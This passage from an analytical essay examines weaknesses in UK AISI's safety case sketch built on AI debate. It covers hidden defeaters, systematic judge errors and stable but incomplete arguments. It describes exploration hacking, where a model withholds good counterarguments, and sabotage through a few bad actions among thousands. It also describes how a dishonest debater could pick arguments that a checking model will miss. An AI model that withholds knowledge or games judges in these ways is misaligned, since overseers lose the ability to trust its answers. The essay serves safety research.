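UK AISI supports the claim about wrong answers by comparing debate with an imaginary procedure, M, which writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has simulated human judges rule on every path through them. For this argument to work, debate must give nearly the same answers as M, and M's answers must mostly be true.

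One of the sketch's recorded defeaters is that an argument could use a term in different senses in different subclaims, as in the iceberg debate. If judges see only the final subclaims, M could miss the change of meaning even though it examines every path. UK AISI says cross-examination avoids this problem, but prover-estimator debate, the protocol used in the sketch, does not. It hopes a future protocol can combine the two.

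A hidden defeater also threatens the assumption of good human input. The sketch requires only a limit on systematic errors, because random errors by judges should cancel out during training. But a missing fact causes systematic errors, because all judges who see the bridge argument without the crack are likely to make the same mistake. UK AISI suggests testing judges in fields such as mathematics, where the right answers are known, and acknowledges that the results may not carry over to other fields. Hidden defeaters are a specific reason to expect this. A valid deduction cannot have one, so judges could do very well on mathematical proofs without facing the problem.

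The sketch's stability assumption doesn't protect against this error, because it concerns only small errors in the listed subclaims. When an argument is unstable, prover-estimator debate is supposed to give no answer, which is safe but unhelpful. But Alice's argument about the bridge can be stable even though it leaves out the crack, so the protocol could return a wrong answer when it should have returned none.

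If Bob knows about the crack but keeps quiet, the claim that training has reached near-optimal play may be false. UK AISI calls one cause of this *exploration hacking*, where a model avoids trying high-reward strategies so that training doesn't reinforce them. Its example is a model that withholds good counterarguments because it doesn't want people to know them. The sketch requires a guarantee against this, but UK AISI says nobody yet knows how to provide a robust one. A commenter on the post argues that a complete solution would have to make an AI system reveal everything it knows that people could verify, which may be almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

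The sketch also needs a side-claim that its list of potential problems with M is complete. The proposed evidence for this is a sufficient amount of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find faults). The side-claim resembles the premise that nothing is abnormal about the bridge, and is equally hard to prove by listing exceptions.

The sketch allows for errors that nobody has predicted by assuming that each remaining error has the worst possible effect and arguing that there will be too few to matter. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions and serious sabotage would need 20 bad ones. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the expected number of bad actions is two. If hidden defeaters raise the true rate to 1 per cent, the expected number rises to 20. Continued training won't reliably reduce this rate, because it uses the same judgements that missed the errors.

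Before anyone uses the agent's paper, it must also pass several debates. If each debate had an independent 72 per cent chance of exposing a given defeater, three debates would miss it about 2 per cent of the time. But if the judge lacks the same fact in all three, repeating the debate doesn't help. A paper that reports a successful experiment and omits a failed one may contain no false statement, so it could also pass if the debaters are asked only whether any of its claims are untrue. UK AISI acknowledges this weakness and suggests also debating the agent's actions while it prepares the paper.

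### Using these methods in a debate

The police method could work in debates where a reliable outside body has already listed the exceptions, such as a debate about whether someone qualifies for a benefit. But most questions that debate is meant to answer have no such list. A debater may also want the judge to miss an exception, whereas the police and prosecutors who wrote the fraud rules wanted to include the ones that matter.

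A protocol could borrow the practice of recording defeaters by requiring Alice to list the doubts she has considered and her answer to each. But if she is dishonest, she can list 20 doubts that are easy to answer and leave out the crack. The long list may make the judge more confident in a false conclusion. Companies that write safety cases for their own products face a similar temptation.

It would be safer for someone with no stake in the debate to write the list. For example, a separate language model could read each step and suggest exceptions, which the debaters would then have to address. The results of Gohar and colleagues suggest that this could reveal many ordinary defeaters with little effort. But if Alice can predict what the model will miss, she can choose an argument with that kind of defeater, such as a doubtful assumption built into a claim. The fish-counting estimate would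 also fail, because Alice would be choosing defeaters that every searcher tends to miss. An experiment should therefore let the dishonest debater study the model's suggestions before choosing an argument.

A participant in the discussion below UK AISI's post proposes letting a debater argue that a question lies outside the range where people have tested a rule, which could help when nobody can name the exception. Physicists similarly found signs that Newton's theory had limits long before they had theories to replace it. Bob might not know whether a weld is bad, but he could point out that the inspectors have never checked their method on this kind of weld. That is a good reason to doubt Alice's inference even if the bridge turns out to be sound, and a judge can check it against the inspection records. Another participant objects that people often can't define the range in which their theories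 are reliable. The judge would also have to leave some questions unanswered even when the debaters know the answer.
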